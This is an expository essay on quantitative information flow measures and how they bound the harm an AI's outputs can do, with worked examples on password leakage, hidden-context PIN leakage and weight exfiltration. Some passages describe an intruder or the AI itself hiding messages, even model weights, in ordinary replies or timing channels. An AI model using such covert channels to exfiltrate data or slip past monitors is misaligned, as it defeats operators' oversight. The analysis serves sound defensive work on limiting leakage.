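# Quantitative information flow and the harm an AI's outputs can do

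## Background: outputs as channels, and four things they might convey

Quantitative information flow is a branch of computer security that measures how much a system's outputs reveal about something an observer does not know. The usual unit is the bit, the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Researchers developed the field for programs that handle passwords, votes and encryption keys. Some now apply it to large language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, which affect the outside world almost entirely through the text they output.

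Counting that text at least limits how much can be stolen. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, observed that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, a thief cannot have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever the method of attack. Whether counting bits also limits harm depends on the output. Harm rises with the number of bits when the output is a large stolen file, but the two are much more loosely related when it is a sentence of dangerous advice. To see why, we need to be precise about what a bit of information measures and what the information is about.

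### A password checker as a channel

In this field, a channel is a table of probabilities. Each row stands for a possible value of the secret and each column for a possible output. Each entry gives the probability of that output when the secret has that value, so every row sums to one. The table leaves out the system's inner workings.

*On Bounding Problems of Quantitative Information Flow* (Yasuoka and Terauchi, 2010) gives a small example. A password is 00, 01, 10 or 11. An attacker types 01, and the program accepts or rejects the guess.

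| Secret password | Probability of "accept" | Probability of "reject" |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 1 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 |

What the attacker learns depends on what the attacker believed beforehand. The prior is the set of probabilities that the receiver of the output assigns to the possible secrets before seeing anything. Suppose the attacker thinks all four passwords equally likely. Shannon entropy, named after Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948, turns this uncertainty into a number:

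H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x))

Each value contributes its "surprise", log₂ (1/p), weighted by how often it occurs. Four equally likely passwords give an entropy of 2 bits.

Now the attacker sees the output. One time in four the program accepts, and no uncertainty remains. Three times in four it rejects, which leaves three equally likely passwords and an entropy of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The average of these two outcomes is the conditional entropy, written H(X|Y): ¾ × 1.58, or about 1.19 bits. Subtracting it from the original 2 bits gives the mutual information:

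I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) ≈ 0.81 bits

A program that simply printed the password would score the full 2 bits.

The same program can leak very different amounts of information to different attackers. Clark, Hunt and Malacaria (2007), in *A static analysis for quantifying information flow in a simple imperative language*, imagine an attacker who gets one try at a colleague's eight-character password. If the attacker has learned that the password is one of eight colour words, the attempt leaks about 0.54 bits. If the attacker knows only that one user in eight picks from 256 common dictionary words and the rest choose from everything else, it leaks about 0.006 bits. If the company assigns passwords at random from all 2⁵⁶ possibilities, the leak is below 10⁻¹⁵ bits. They advise choosing a prior that models the attacker's actual uncertainty, even where the defender has better statistics.

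The attacker's beliefs may also be wrong. *Belief in Information Flow*, by Clarkson, Myers and Schneider, gives the example of an attacker who is 98% sure that the password is A and gives B and C a 1% chance each. The password is C. The attacker tries A, fails, and now thinks B and C equally likely. The attacker's uncertainty, measured by entropy, has risen from roughly 0.16 bits to 1 bit, even though the attacker is closer to the truth. Clarkson and colleagues therefore proposed measuring the accuracy of beliefs. Mutual information measures the reduction in entropy and is never negative, but only because it averages over all outcomes and treats the prior as correct.

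A defender who doesn't know what the attacker believes can look for the worst prior. Shannon capacity is the largest mutual information that any prior can produce. For the password checker it is 1 bit, reached when the attacker gives the guessed password a probability of one half. The capacity of any program with no randomness is the logarithm of the number of different outputs it can produce, so a program that can only accept or reject has a capacity of at most one bit per run. Over many uses of a channel, a sender can transmit with as few errors as desired at any rate below capacity, but not above it. *Beyond Epsilon* describes another worst-case measure, whose logarithm is called min-capacity, as a tight bound over all priors and all gain functions, which are tables of what each action is worth to the attacker.

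*Beyond Epsilon* (2026) adds up the largest entry in each column of the table and takes the logarithm of the sum. For the password checker, the sum is 2, so the result is again 1 bit.

### From no leaks to small leaks

Computer security began with a stricter standard called noninterference, under which nothing that one part of a system does may influence what another part later sees. Researchers at SRI, an American research institute, developed the theory, which suited military computers that held files at several levels of classification. In the terms above, a program satisfies noninterference when every row of its table is the same, so its output does not depend on the secret. Yasuoka and Terauchi show that this is equivalent to zero leakage, as long as the prior does not rule out any value of the secret.

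Very few useful programs pass this test. Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, gives two examples that cannot. An election system must keep each vote secret but publish the tally, which depends on the votes. A password checker must reject wrong guesses, and each rejection lets the attacker rule out one possible password. *Quantitative Information Flow with Monads in Haskell* (2020) makes the more general point that probably most programs that handle a secret must release part of it to achieve anything. The same is true of language models, since a model would be useless if its replies did not depend on its training or on the documents it was given.

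Security researchers therefore began to ask how much a program leaks. According to Clarkson and colleagues, the new rule typically limits the leak to "at most k bits" per run. This permits the password checker and forbids the program that prints the password. The rule must also limit the number of runs, as Clark and colleagues show by comparing two programs that each return a single yes or no. One tests whether a secret number equals the attacker's guess, and the other tests whether it is smaller than the guess. If the secret is a 20-bit number and all values are equally likely, an attacker needs about half a million tries on average with the equality test, but only 20 with the other program, by halving the range each time.

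### How many bits a model's text can carry

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, describe the process in two steps. The model first computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula known as softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

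p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

The operator sets the temperature T. When T is near zero, almost all the probability goes to the token with the highest score. Higher values spread it more evenly across the tokens. The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities. One common method lays the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, generates a random number in that range, and picks the token whose segment contains the number. The software adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

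The size of the vocabulary limits how much information each token can carry. For a vocabulary of 100,277 tokens, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues put this limit at log₂ 100,277, or 16.61 bits. A 500-token reply can then carry at most about 8,300 bits, roughly a kilobyte. Calculating this limit requires no assumptions about the model, the reader or the subject.

Ordinary text falls far short of it, because most tokens are easy to guess. Shannon estimated the entropy of English by asking people to guess the next character of a text. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, used language models as the guessers. They found that in many kinds of text the next character keeps getting easier to predict as the model sees more of the preceding text, up to about 10,000 characters. Text that a model writes itself can be even more predictable. Wang, Yu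 and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, collected over a million tokens from Alibaba's Qwen3-8B as it reasoned through competition mathematics. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth had an entropy above 0.672, which is less than one bit whether the logarithm is natural or base 2.

By Shannon's source coding theorem, the entropy of a source is the shortest average length, in bits, to which anyone can compress its messages without loss. Arithmetic coding nearly reaches this limit. As *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) explains, the method represents a whole text as an interval between 0 and 1, and each token narrows the interval in proportion to its probability. A token with probability ½ followed by one with probability ¼ leaves an interval of width ⅛, which takes about log₂ 8 = 3 bits to identify. Likely tokens barely narrow the interval,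 so they add almost no bits. By the formula in *Information Capacity* (2025), the overhead for an entire text is less than two bits, apart from a small amount for rounding in the arithmetic.

Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues tried this on a large collection of real chatbot conversations. Using probabilities from an open model, they compressed the text to 0.18 of its size at the vocabulary ceiling. Adding small modules, each trained on one topic, reduced the ratio to 0.09. With a ceiling of 16.6 bits per token, those ratios would mean about 3 and 1.5 bits per token, though the conversion is rough because vocabularies differ between models. The true entropy could be lower, since the compressing model's predictions were not perfect.

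These lower figures can understate what a reader learns, because the entropy per token, the average unpredictability of each token, depends on whose predictions one uses. Suppose a model has memorised a 40-digit code and recites it on request. The model is nearly certain of every digit, so by its own probabilities the entropy is close to zero, but a reader who had no idea of the code learns about 133 bits. Entropy can also overstate what an output reveals. Smith notes that a program that flips coins produces output with plenty of entropy but may leak nothing. An operator who wants to limit what a reader learns has to work from the reader's prior or use the 16.6-bit ceiling.

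### What later processing can and cannot do

A reader rarely stops at the raw output. Someone may translate it, summarise it, or feed it to another model. Each such step is a second channel that takes the first channel's output as its input. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (2025) calls the combination a cascade and obtains its table by multiplying the two tables as matrices. The data-processing inequality puts a limit on every cascade. If Y is the model's output and Z is anything computed from Y without further access to the secret X, then

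I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

Processing an output cannot add information about the secret, however clever the processing is. A defender can therefore measure leakage when the output is released and ignore what happens afterwards.

The condition about further access matters because a reader who consults a second source that also depends on the secret has opened another channel, which the defender must count too. Background knowledge can also change how useful an output is. An encrypted file may be unreadable to most people and fully readable to someone with the key, but even that person learns no more bits than the file contains.

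The inequality also does not account for the attacker's effort. Smith deliberately assumes the worst case, in which the attacker draws every conclusion the output permits, however long the computation would take. That assumption is cautious for a defender guarding a password, but it becomes awkward when the "secret" is something a reader could in principle have worked out alone.

### Four kinds of secret, and a harm that may need none

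None of these definitions specifies what the secret X is, and for an AI system it could be at least four different things.

**Private data in the model's context.** A chatbot's context may contain a company's hidden instructions, or a user's medical records or password. This case is the closest to the problem the field originally studied, because the secret is a definite string that its owner wants to keep private. *Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) treats a model's reply as the output of a channel, and the hidden instructions as one of the things an attacker tries to recover. Such secrets can be too small for any workable limit on reply length to protect. A random four-digit PIN, for example, holds 13.3 bits, which is less than the maximum a single token can carry.

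**The model's own weights** are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training produces and determine how the model behaves. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues consider a model of one terabyte, or about eight trillion bits. A thief who gets a few thousand of those bits has almost nothing, so weights are the most promising candidate for protection by counting bits.

An output might convey **hazardous knowledge that the model has and the user lacks**, such as a method for making a weapon. No single variable in the program holds this secret, and whether it is a secret depends on the reader, since the same paragraph may teach a novice a great deal and a specialist nothing. The worst-case view of computation, which gives the reader unlimited time to reason, can miss this kind of harm. If the answer follows from published textbooks, such a reader learns nothing from the model, but a real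 reader may need months to work it out. A useful measure has to start from what the user would have believed without the model's help.

**A message that the AI or an intruder wants to send.** Clark and colleagues distinguish a sender who is trying to get information out from an owner who never meant to leak anything. They trace the first case to military worries about an insider with access to confidential files. Someone who chooses the inputs can use the channel as efficiently as it allows, so Shannon capacity is the natural measure. The message can be about anything. An intruder who controls the server could even send the model's weights by hiding them in ordinary replies. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues note that the best hiding schemes can embed almost as many bits as the entropy of the text, so a defender is better off when the model's writing is more predictable.

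Influence on the reader fits this scheme poorly. A reply can flatter someone, frighten them or persuade them to do something they will regret without telling them any new facts. An operator can still count the bits in the text, but there may be no secret that they convey information about.

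## How leakage is measured, and why the choice of measure matters

*Quantitative security* (2025), a set of lecture slides from Aarhus University, gives two tests for a measure of leakage. The measure should be zero for a program that leaks nothing, and values above zero should be in proportion to the actual threat. Mutual information passes the first test, but Smith showed in 2009 that it fails the second, harder one. His argument uses two short programs that handle a secret number 8k bits long, with every value equally likely.

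### Two programs with similar scores

The all-or-nothing program prints the whole secret if it is a multiple of 8, and otherwise prints 1. The low-bits program always prints the last k+1 bits of the secret.

Neither program uses randomness, so the mutual information is simply the entropy of the output. The low-bits program has 2^(k+1) equally likely outputs, which gives k+1 bits. The all-or-nothing program prints 1 seven times in eight, and prints each of the 2^(8k−3) multiples of 8 with probability 2^(−8k):

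I(X;Y) = ⅞ log₂ (8/7) + 2^(8k−3) × 2^(−8k) × 8k ≈ 0.169 + k

The low-bits program leaks slightly more by this measure. But an attacker who watches the all-or-nothing program learns the entire secret an eighth of the time. An attacker who watches the low-bits program sees only the last k+1 bits, and has a 2^−(7k−1) chance of guessing the other 7k−1 in one try.

When k = 2, the secret has 16 bits and 65,536 possible values. The mutual information is 2.17 bits for the all-or-nothing program, and the chance of guessing the secret correctly is about 1 in 8. For the low-bits program, the mutual information is higher, at 3 bits, but the chance is only about 1 in 8,192. When k = 16, the secret is as long as a 128-bit encryption key. The mutual information is then 16.2 bits for the all-or-nothing program and 17 bits for the low-bits program, while the chances of a correct guess are 1 in 8 and 1 in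 2¹¹¹.

Averaging the number of bits leaked can make very different risks look equal. Suppose a secret has 8k bits of uncertainty. A system that reveals the whole secret an eighth of the time leaks k bits on average, the same as a system that reveals k bits every time. But an attacker with one guess will succeed at least an eighth of the time against the first system, while against the second they must still guess the remaining 7k bits.

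Mutual information does have a practical meaning, but for a different attacker. *An axiomatization of information flow measures* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2019) explains that Shannon entropy is roughly the average number of yes-no questions someone would need to find the secret, if they could ask whether it is in any set they choose. Another measure, guessing entropy, is the average number of guesses needed by someone with unlimited tries. For the 16-bit secret, that attacker needs about 4,100 guesses after seeing the low bits and about 25,000 after seeing the all-or-nothing output. The low-bits program is therefore worse against an attacker with unlimited guesses, but far safer against one whom the system locks out after a few attempts.

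The same gap appears when researchers measure leaks from language models. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) reports how much entropy remains in a two-digit secret in a model's context after the model has produced outputs. With no leakage, the figure would be log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. In the leakiest set-ups, it fell to 2.06 bits for Anthropic's Opus and 0.54 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but stayed at 6.62 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano. An average of 2.06 bits is compatible with a one-try success rate anywhere from about 24% (if about four candidates always remain equally likely) to about 80% (if one candidate stands out and the other 99 share the remaining probability). The paper also counts how often an attacker recovers the whole secret, which can't be calculated from the entropy.

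### Vulnerability and min-capacity

Converting an entropy of H bits into a guessing probability of 2^(−H) can greatly underestimate the chance of a correct guess. *Quantitative Information Flow*, a set of course slides by Gaboardi and Stoughton, gives an example with ten possible values and an entropy of about 2.44 bits. The formula gives an 18% chance of guessing correctly, but the real chance is 50% because one of the values has probability one half.

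Smith proposed starting from the guessing probability instead. The vulnerability of a secret is the probability of its most likely value, which is what a sensible attacker with one try would guess:

V(X) = max p(x), taken over all values x

Once the attacker has seen the output, the best guess may differ from one output to another. The vulnerability afterwards is the average chance of success:

V(X|Y) = Σ max p(x) p(y|x)

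The sum runs over the outputs y, and for each output the attacker picks the x that makes the product largest. Min-entropy leakage is the logarithm of the improvement, log₂ (V(X|Y) / V(X)). The name comes from min-entropy, which is log₂ (1/V(X)).

For the 16-bit secret, the vulnerability starts at 1 in 65,536. The all-or-nothing program has 8,193 possible outputs and multiplies the vulnerability by 8,193, a leakage of about 13 bits. The low-bits program has eight outputs and multiplies the vulnerability by 8, a leakage of 3 bits. The scores now reflect how much more dangerous the all-or-nothing program is when an attacker gets a single guess.

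For an AI's answer, V(X|Y) is the chance that a reader who wants a password from the model's context guesses it on the first try. Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues measured almost exactly this in *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs* (2026). They placed four-digit PINs in a model's context, asked it to do unrelated tasks, and tried to infer each PIN from about 20 outputs. They recovered 24 of 50 exactly. A blind guess succeeds once in 10,000 tries, so the outputs raised the success rate about 4,800-fold, a min-entropy leakage of roughly 12.2 of the 13.3 bits in a random PIN.

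An operator needs to know the vulnerability after an output (the chance of a correct guess) as well as the leakage, because leakage measures only the ratio by which the output raised that chance. An output leaks one bit if it raises the chance from 2⁻¹²⁸ to 2⁻¹²⁷, which does no harm, but also if it raises the chance from one half to certainty.

Both depend on the prior. Min-capacity, the largest min-entropy leakage that any prior can produce, does not. It has a simple formula, which *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) credits to Braun, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi:

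min-capacity = log₂ Σ max p(y|x)

This is the sum of the largest entry in each column, which came to 2 for the password checker. No p(x) is larger than V(X), so replacing p(x) with V(X) in the formula for V(X|Y) cannot lower the result. V(X|Y) is therefore at most V(X) times the sum of the column maxima. If all secrets are equally likely, every p(x) equals V(X) and the leakage reaches the limit. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (2022) notes that information theorists call this limit maximal leakage.

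Suppose a chatbot has read a patient's file and writes the patient a message. The patient's employer cannot read the message but learns its tone.

| Condition in the file | Reassuring | Neutral | Urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Mild | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Serious | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The column maxima are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6. They add up to 1.9, so the min-capacity is log₂ 1.9, or about 0.93 bits. An employer who thought the three conditions equally likely would guess correctly a third of the time without the tone and 63% of the time with it.

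In a program with no randomness, every column that can occur has a maximum of 1, so min-capacity equals Shannon capacity. Shannon capacity would therefore also have been 13 bits for the all-or-nothing program. Mutual information was misleading in Smith's example because he computed it for one particular prior, under which most of the outputs were rare. For programs that use randomness, Chatzikokolakis, Alvim and colleagues (2013) state in *Measuring Information Leakage using Gain Functions* that min-capacity is never smaller than Shannon capacity. For a chatbot, both capacities are at most 16.6 bits per token, because that ceiling counts every reply the model could write.

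### When the receiver wants something other than the exact secret

Now suppose the employer starts out 80% sure that the patient has no condition, and gives "mild" and "serious" 10% each. Without the tone, the best guess is "none", which is right 80% of the time. With the tone, the best guess is right with probability 0.56 + 0.16 + 0.08, which is still 80%. The min-entropy leakage is zero, because "none" remains the best single guess whatever the tone. But an urgent message raises the probability of a serious condition from 10% to 37.5%, and an employer looking for an excuse to dismiss someone might well act on that.

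Gain functions, which Alvim, Chatzikokolakis, Palamidessi and Smith introduced in 2012, deal with such cases. A gain function g(w,x) states what the action w is worth to the receiver when the secret is x. The receiver chooses the action with the best expected gain:

V_g(X) = max Σ p(x) g(w,x), taken over all actions w

The gain after the output, V_g(X|Y), is the best expected gain given each output, averaged over outputs. The g-leakage is log₂ (V_g(X|Y) / V_g(X)). If the only actions are guesses, worth 1 when right and 0 when wrong, g-leakage equals min-entropy leakage.

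With the same channel and prior, suppose the employer now gains 10 from correctly identifying a serious condition and 1 from correctly identifying either of the others. Before learning the tone, the employer's best action is to assume the condition is serious, with an expected gain of 0.1 × 10 = 1. Afterwards, the employer assumes "none" if the message is reassuring and "serious" otherwise, for an expected gain of 0.56 + 0.3 + 0.6 = 1.46. The g-leakage is log₂ 1.46, or about 0.55 bits.

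**Partial guesses.** Chatzikokolakis and colleagues describe a database of 1,000 users, each with a random 10-bit password. A program picks a user at random and reveals that user's password. To an attacker who wants the whole database, the program leaks 10 bits out of 10,000. To one who wants a particular person's password, it leaks 1.016 bits out of 10, since it will probably pick someone else. But if the attacker wants to get into any account, the chance of success rises from 1 in 1,024 to certainty, so all 10 bits leak. The leakage of a chatbot's hidden instructions also depends on what the attacker wants. A competitor may need only their gist, and a measure that counts only word-for-word copies would not include that loss.

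**Several tries, or a penalty for mistakes.** Smith compared the all-or-nothing program with a third, the high-bits program, which always prints all but the last three bits of the secret. The two have almost the same min-entropy leakage, because an attacker who has narrowed the secret down to eight values also guesses it correctly an eighth of the time. The table gives all three programs' results for a 16-bit secret. In its last row, the attacker gains 1 for a correct guess, loses 1 for a wrong guess, and gets 0 for not guessing.

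| What the attacker gets | All-or-nothing | High-bits | Low-bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 2.17 bits | 13 bits | 3 bits |
| Success with one guess | 12.5% | 12.5% | 0.012% |
| Success with three guesses | 12.5% | 37.5% | 0.037% |
| Expected gain when mistakes cost 1 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 |

The high-bits and all-or-nothing programs are equally dangerous when an attacker gets one guess, but the high-bits program is more dangerous when the attacker gets three. Extra guesses barely help an attacker who has just seen the all-or-nothing program print 1. If wrong guesses are heavily penalized, the all-or-nothing program is more dangerous because its output shows the attacker when it is safe to guess. An attacker who has seen the high bits would be wrong seven times in eight and does better not to guess.

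The same contrast applies to dangerous advice. A reader who can test many recipes with little effort or risk gains most from an AI that always narrows the options to a short list. If a failed attempt could injure the reader or attract the police, the reader gains more from an AI that is usually useless but occasionally gives an answer they can recognise as correct.

Extra guesses increase an attacker's chance of success but not necessarily the leakage, because they also help an attacker who has seen nothing. In the PIN experiment, Bhardwaj and colleagues had the right PIN among their top five candidates for 36 of the 50. Five blind guesses succeed once in 2,000 attempts, so the improvement is 1,440-fold, or 10.5 bits, compared with 12.2 bits for a single guess. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues give a general result that a channel's capacity for an attacker with several guesses never exceeds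 its capacity for an attacker with one. This follows from a theorem that min-capacity is an upper bound on g-leakage for every gain function with values between 0 and 1.

Penalties for wrong guesses can make it impossible to measure leakage as a ratio. In the last row of the table, the attacker's best gain before seeing anything is 0, from declining to guess, and we can't divide by zero. One remedy is to subtract instead of dividing. Another is to shift the scale so that a wrong guess earns 0, declining to guess ½ and a correct guess 1. On that scale, the all-or-nothing program leaks 0.17 bits and the high-bits program leaks none. Alvim and colleagues use only gain functions for which the attacker's best expected gain is never negative, partly because a ratio between a positive and a negative number would be meaningless.

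They also prove that a measure of vulnerability is the V_g of some gain function if it changes smoothly with the prior and if, under that measure, seeing an output never hurts the receiver on average. Shannon entropy also fits if one counts losses instead of gains. The receiver announces a probability for every possible secret and loses log₂ (1/p), where p is the probability announced for the true secret. Choosing a measure therefore amounts to choosing a goal for the receiver.

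A defender must also choose whether to measure the average vulnerability over all outputs or the vulnerability after the worst single output. If a chatbot prints a customer's password in one reply out of a million, the average vulnerability is tiny and the worst case is 1. The average suits a company that expects frequent small losses, but it hides the harm to the customer whose password was printed.

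### Receivers whose beliefs are wrong

Everything so far has assumed that the receiver's prior is correct. Clarkson and colleagues dropped that assumption. Their measure compares the probability that the receiver gives to the true secret before and after the output:

flow = log₂ (belief in the truth afterwards / belief in the truth before)

The attacker in their example is 98% sure that the password is A. If it is A, a successful login raises that belief to certainty, a flow of only 0.03 bits. If the password is C, trying A and failing raises the attacker's belief in C from 1% to 50%, a flow of 5.64 bits. Trying B and failing again adds 1 bit. The total of 6.64 bits is far more than the 1.6 bits needed to store one of three passwords, because most of the flow corrects the attacker's mistaken belief.

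The flow can also be negative, which Clarkson and colleagues call misinformation. In their example, a faulty password checker gives the wrong response 10% of the time. When it accepts A although the password is C, the attacker becomes even more confident in A, and the flow is about minus 3 bits. Averaged over both responses, the faulty checker conveys about 2.3 bits to this attacker, less than half as much as the reliable one.

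When applied to an AI's answer, the measure is positive only if the answer moves the reader's beliefs closer to the truth. If a chatbot confidently invents a false answer and the reader believes it, the flow is negative, however long the answer is. Clarkson, Myers and Schneider (2009) later proved that programs without randomness cannot misinform. Their proof doesn't show that this is true of chatbots that give the same reply every time, because they assume an attacker who knows the program's code and draws the right inferences from its output, and people who read a chatbot's reply don't have that knowledge.

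This measure has the same weakness as mutual information, though. Smith pointed out that if the receiver's beliefs are correct, the average flow equals the mutual information, so the all-or-nothing program looks harmless again. Hamadou, Palamidessi and Sassone (2016), in *Quantifying Leakage in the Presence of Unreliable Sources of Information*, therefore combined beliefs with vulnerability. Their attacker guesses the value they believe is most likely, and the measure is how often that guess is right.

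In one of their examples, the secret is 0, 1, 2 or 3. It is odd 96% of the time, but the attacker is convinced that it is even. The attacker's first guess succeeds only 2% of the time, while someone who knew the true probabilities would succeed 49% of the time. After one run of a sample program, the attacker's success rate rises to 53%, which counts as 4.7 bits of leakage from a secret that holds at most 2 bits. Here too, the success rate after the run is a better guide to the danger than the leakage.

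This kind of leakage can be negative, although Hamadou and colleagues state as a theorem that it never is. Suppose the secret is A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, but the receiver believes the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. If the secret is A, the system outputs "clear" or "unclear" with equal probability. If it is B, the output is always "unclear". Without any output, the receiver guesses A and is right 90% of the time. After "unclear", the receiver compares 0.6 × ½ = 0.3 for A with 0.4 for B, switches to B, and is usually wrong. The overall success rate falls to 55%. An AI can therefore make a reader worse off by giving accurate evidence, if the reader already overrates an unlikely explanation.

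### Measuring a single answer

A system that monitors a running AI has to judge each reply individually, so averages over all possible replies are of limited use. The drop in entropy is also unsuitable, because a single output can raise the entropy while bringing the attacker closer to the truth, as the failed login did. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* gives a similar example in which the secret is 00 with probability 7/8, and 10 or 11 with probability 1/16 each, and a program reveals that it is not 00.

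The paper addresses this by imagining two accomplices with the same goal. Bob chooses his action before seeing the output, and Alice chooses hers after. The measure scores both actions by Alice's probabilities, because hers are better informed, and takes the difference. With Shannon's logarithmic loss, Bob loses 4 bits and Alice loses 1, so the leakage is 3 bits. Alice can never score worse than Bob under this measure. The method extends Clarkson and colleagues' approach to any gain function and does not require the monitor to know the true secret.

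Later processing cannot increase leakage on average, but it can increase the leakage from a single answer. Suppose the true answer to a medical query is "no", and a privacy filter that flips the true answer a third of the time outputs "yes". An attacker who trusts the filter guesses wrong. If a second filter, added for extra safety, then flips the "yes" back to "no", the attacker guesses right, even though the second filter lowers the attacker's success rate on average.

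Most of these measures need the channel's table of probabilities. For a secret in an AI's context, a tester who has the model's weights can fill in the relevant column by substituting each candidate secret and calculating how likely the observed reply would have been. Bhardwaj and colleagues did this for all 10,000 PINs. This method doesn't work for hazardous knowledge that a model learned in training, because the context contains no secret to replace. For that kind of secret, researchers compare a user's beliefs before and after questioning the model. Impermissible information leakage, for example, measures how much more strongly the user believes a forbidden correct answer afterward.

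## From a limit on bits to a limit on harm

To calculate g-leakage, an operator needs to know the receiver's prior and aims. An AI with millions of users has receivers whose priors and aims nobody knows. Min-capacity depends only on the channel's table and limits the leakage to every receiver.

### The Miracle theorem

Take a channel with min-capacity k, so that the largest entries in its columns add up to 2^k. For every prior, and every gain function without negative values,

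V_g(X|Y) ≤ 2^k × V_g(X)

Seeing the output multiplies the receiver's best expected gain by at most 2^k. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis, Palamidessi and Smith proved this result, now known as the Miracle theorem, in the 2012 paper that introduced gain functions.

The proof is short. For each output y, the receiver picks the action w with the best expected gain, so the gain after the output is

V_g(X|Y) = Σ_y max_w Σ_x p(x) p(y|x) g(w,x)

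The next step replaces p(y|x) with m(y), the largest entry in column y. Since m(y) is at least p(y|x), this cannot lower the total as long as g(w,x) is never negative. If a gain were negative, multiplying it by a larger number would give a lower product. The proof uses the condition on g only in this step.

V_g(X|Y) ≤ Σ_y max_w Σ_x p(x) m(y) g(w,x)

Since m(y) does not depend on w or x, it can move to the front. What remains behind it is the best expected gain without any output:

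Σ_y m(y) × max_w Σ_x p(x) g(w,x) = 2^k × V_g(X)

The result also has an intuitive explanation. Suppose a program without randomness can send 2^k different messages. Someone who never receives the message could pick one of the possible messages by tossing k coins, then act on it. The pick matches the real message with probability 2^(−k), and in that case this person gains as much as the real receiver. Otherwise they gain at least zero. Their average gain is therefore at least 2^(−k) times the real receiver's, as the theorem states. If they could lose something by acting on the wrong message, those losses might cancel the gain from the lucky matches, and the argument would fail. For a channel with randomness, the person picks message y with probability m(y)/2^k, and the rest of the argument is the same.

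In the earlier example of the employer who learns the tone of a chatbot's message to a patient, the column maxima added up to 1.9. For the employer who most wanted to find serious conditions, the expected gain rose from 1 to 1.46, within the limit of a 1.9-fold increase. *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2014) shows that a receiver reaches the limit if they value each correct guess in inverse proportion to its prior probability. With a prior of 80% "none", 10% "mild" and 10% "serious", that means a gain of 1 for correctly guessing either illness and ⅛ for correctly guessing "none". Every guess is then worth 0.1 before the employer learns the tone, and the best guesses are worth 0.19 afterwards. No factor smaller than 2^k would be safe for every goal, which is why *Compositional security and collateral leakage* (2016)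 describes min-capacity as the most robust estimate of leakage.

Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2019), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, derived the same quantity in a different way. They let the attacker try to guess anything that depends on the secret, and found that the limit stays the same even if the attacker chooses what to guess after seeing the output. This matters for a chatbot because its users may start without a plan and exploit whatever they find.

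### Reading gain as harm

Now let g(w,x) be the harm, on a scale from 0 to 1, done when the receiver takes action w and the unknown is x. The theorem then implies that expected harm with the message is at most 2^k times expected harm without it. Whether this limit holds for a real AI depends on several conditions.

The harm has to depend on something unknown that the message helps the receiver work out, such as a password or the missing step in a recipe. The receiver then has the same actions available with or without the message, which only helps in choosing among them. A message that opens a valve or drives its reader to despair does harm in another way. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure* (2026) gives a related result for bad events that depend on both the message and the unknown. It starts from the probability that the bad event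 would have if the AI always sent the same message, whatever the unknown is, and that message were the one that makes the event most likely. The real probability is at most 2^k times that figure. If one of the possible messages would open the valve every time, the figure is already 1 and the limit is useless.

Harm must also never be negative, which rules out subtracting benefits from it. For example, the all-or-nothing program in the last section raised the best gain from 0 to 0.125 for an attacker who lost 1 for every wrong guess at a 16-bit secret. The program's min-capacity is about 13 bits, so the theorem would limit the best gain to 2^13 times zero, which is zero. Adding 1 to every gain makes the theorem true again, but the limit is then too high to be useful. The best gain rises from 1 to 1.125, while the limit is 8,193 and the largest possible gain is 2.

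The theorem does apply to the harm this attacker causes, because a failed guess does the owner of the secret zero harm, not minus one. But the operator must take the harm expected without the message to be what the attacker could do by trying anyway, which is 1 in 65,536. An operator who looks at past behaviour will see an attacker who never tries, and will wrongly put the figure at zero. Multiplying 1 in 65,536 by 8,193 gives 12.5%, exactly the attacker's success rate once the program starts leaking.

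The same difficulty arises with people who know how to do harm but don't want to. If an AI persuades one of them to act, the harm they do can rise from none to a great deal without their learning any new facts. The theorem still holds because it starts from the most harmful action available to that person, which was already bad before the AI persuaded them, though crime statistics would not have shown it.

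Finally, the operator has to count every way information can leave. If the text carries 10 bits and the timing of the replies carries another 10 that nobody noticed, the true factor is about a million instead of a thousand.

### One in a million

Suppose a six-digit code protects something dangerous, and anyone who enters it correctly does harm of 1 on the scale. A receiver who knows nothing about the code and has one try does expected harm of one millionth. The theorem gives the following limits for an AI that knows the code.

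| Bits the AI can send | Factor | Limit on expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 32 | 0.003% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1% |
| 15 | 32,768 | 3.3% |
| 19 | 524,288 | 52% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | none |

With 10 bits, the AI can narrow a million codes down to about a thousand, so the receiver's chance of guessing the right one is about one in a thousand. With 20 bits, it can send the code itself. The limit then exceeds 1, the top of the scale, so the theorem rules nothing out.

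In general, the limit no longer rules out any level of harm once the message reaches log₂(1/h) bits, where h is the expected harm without the message. Each tenfold error in h shifts this threshold by about 3.3 bits. If the receiver's real chance of guessing the code without the message was one in ten thousand, perhaps because people tend to choose birthdays as codes, then 10 bits allow expected harm of up to about 10%.

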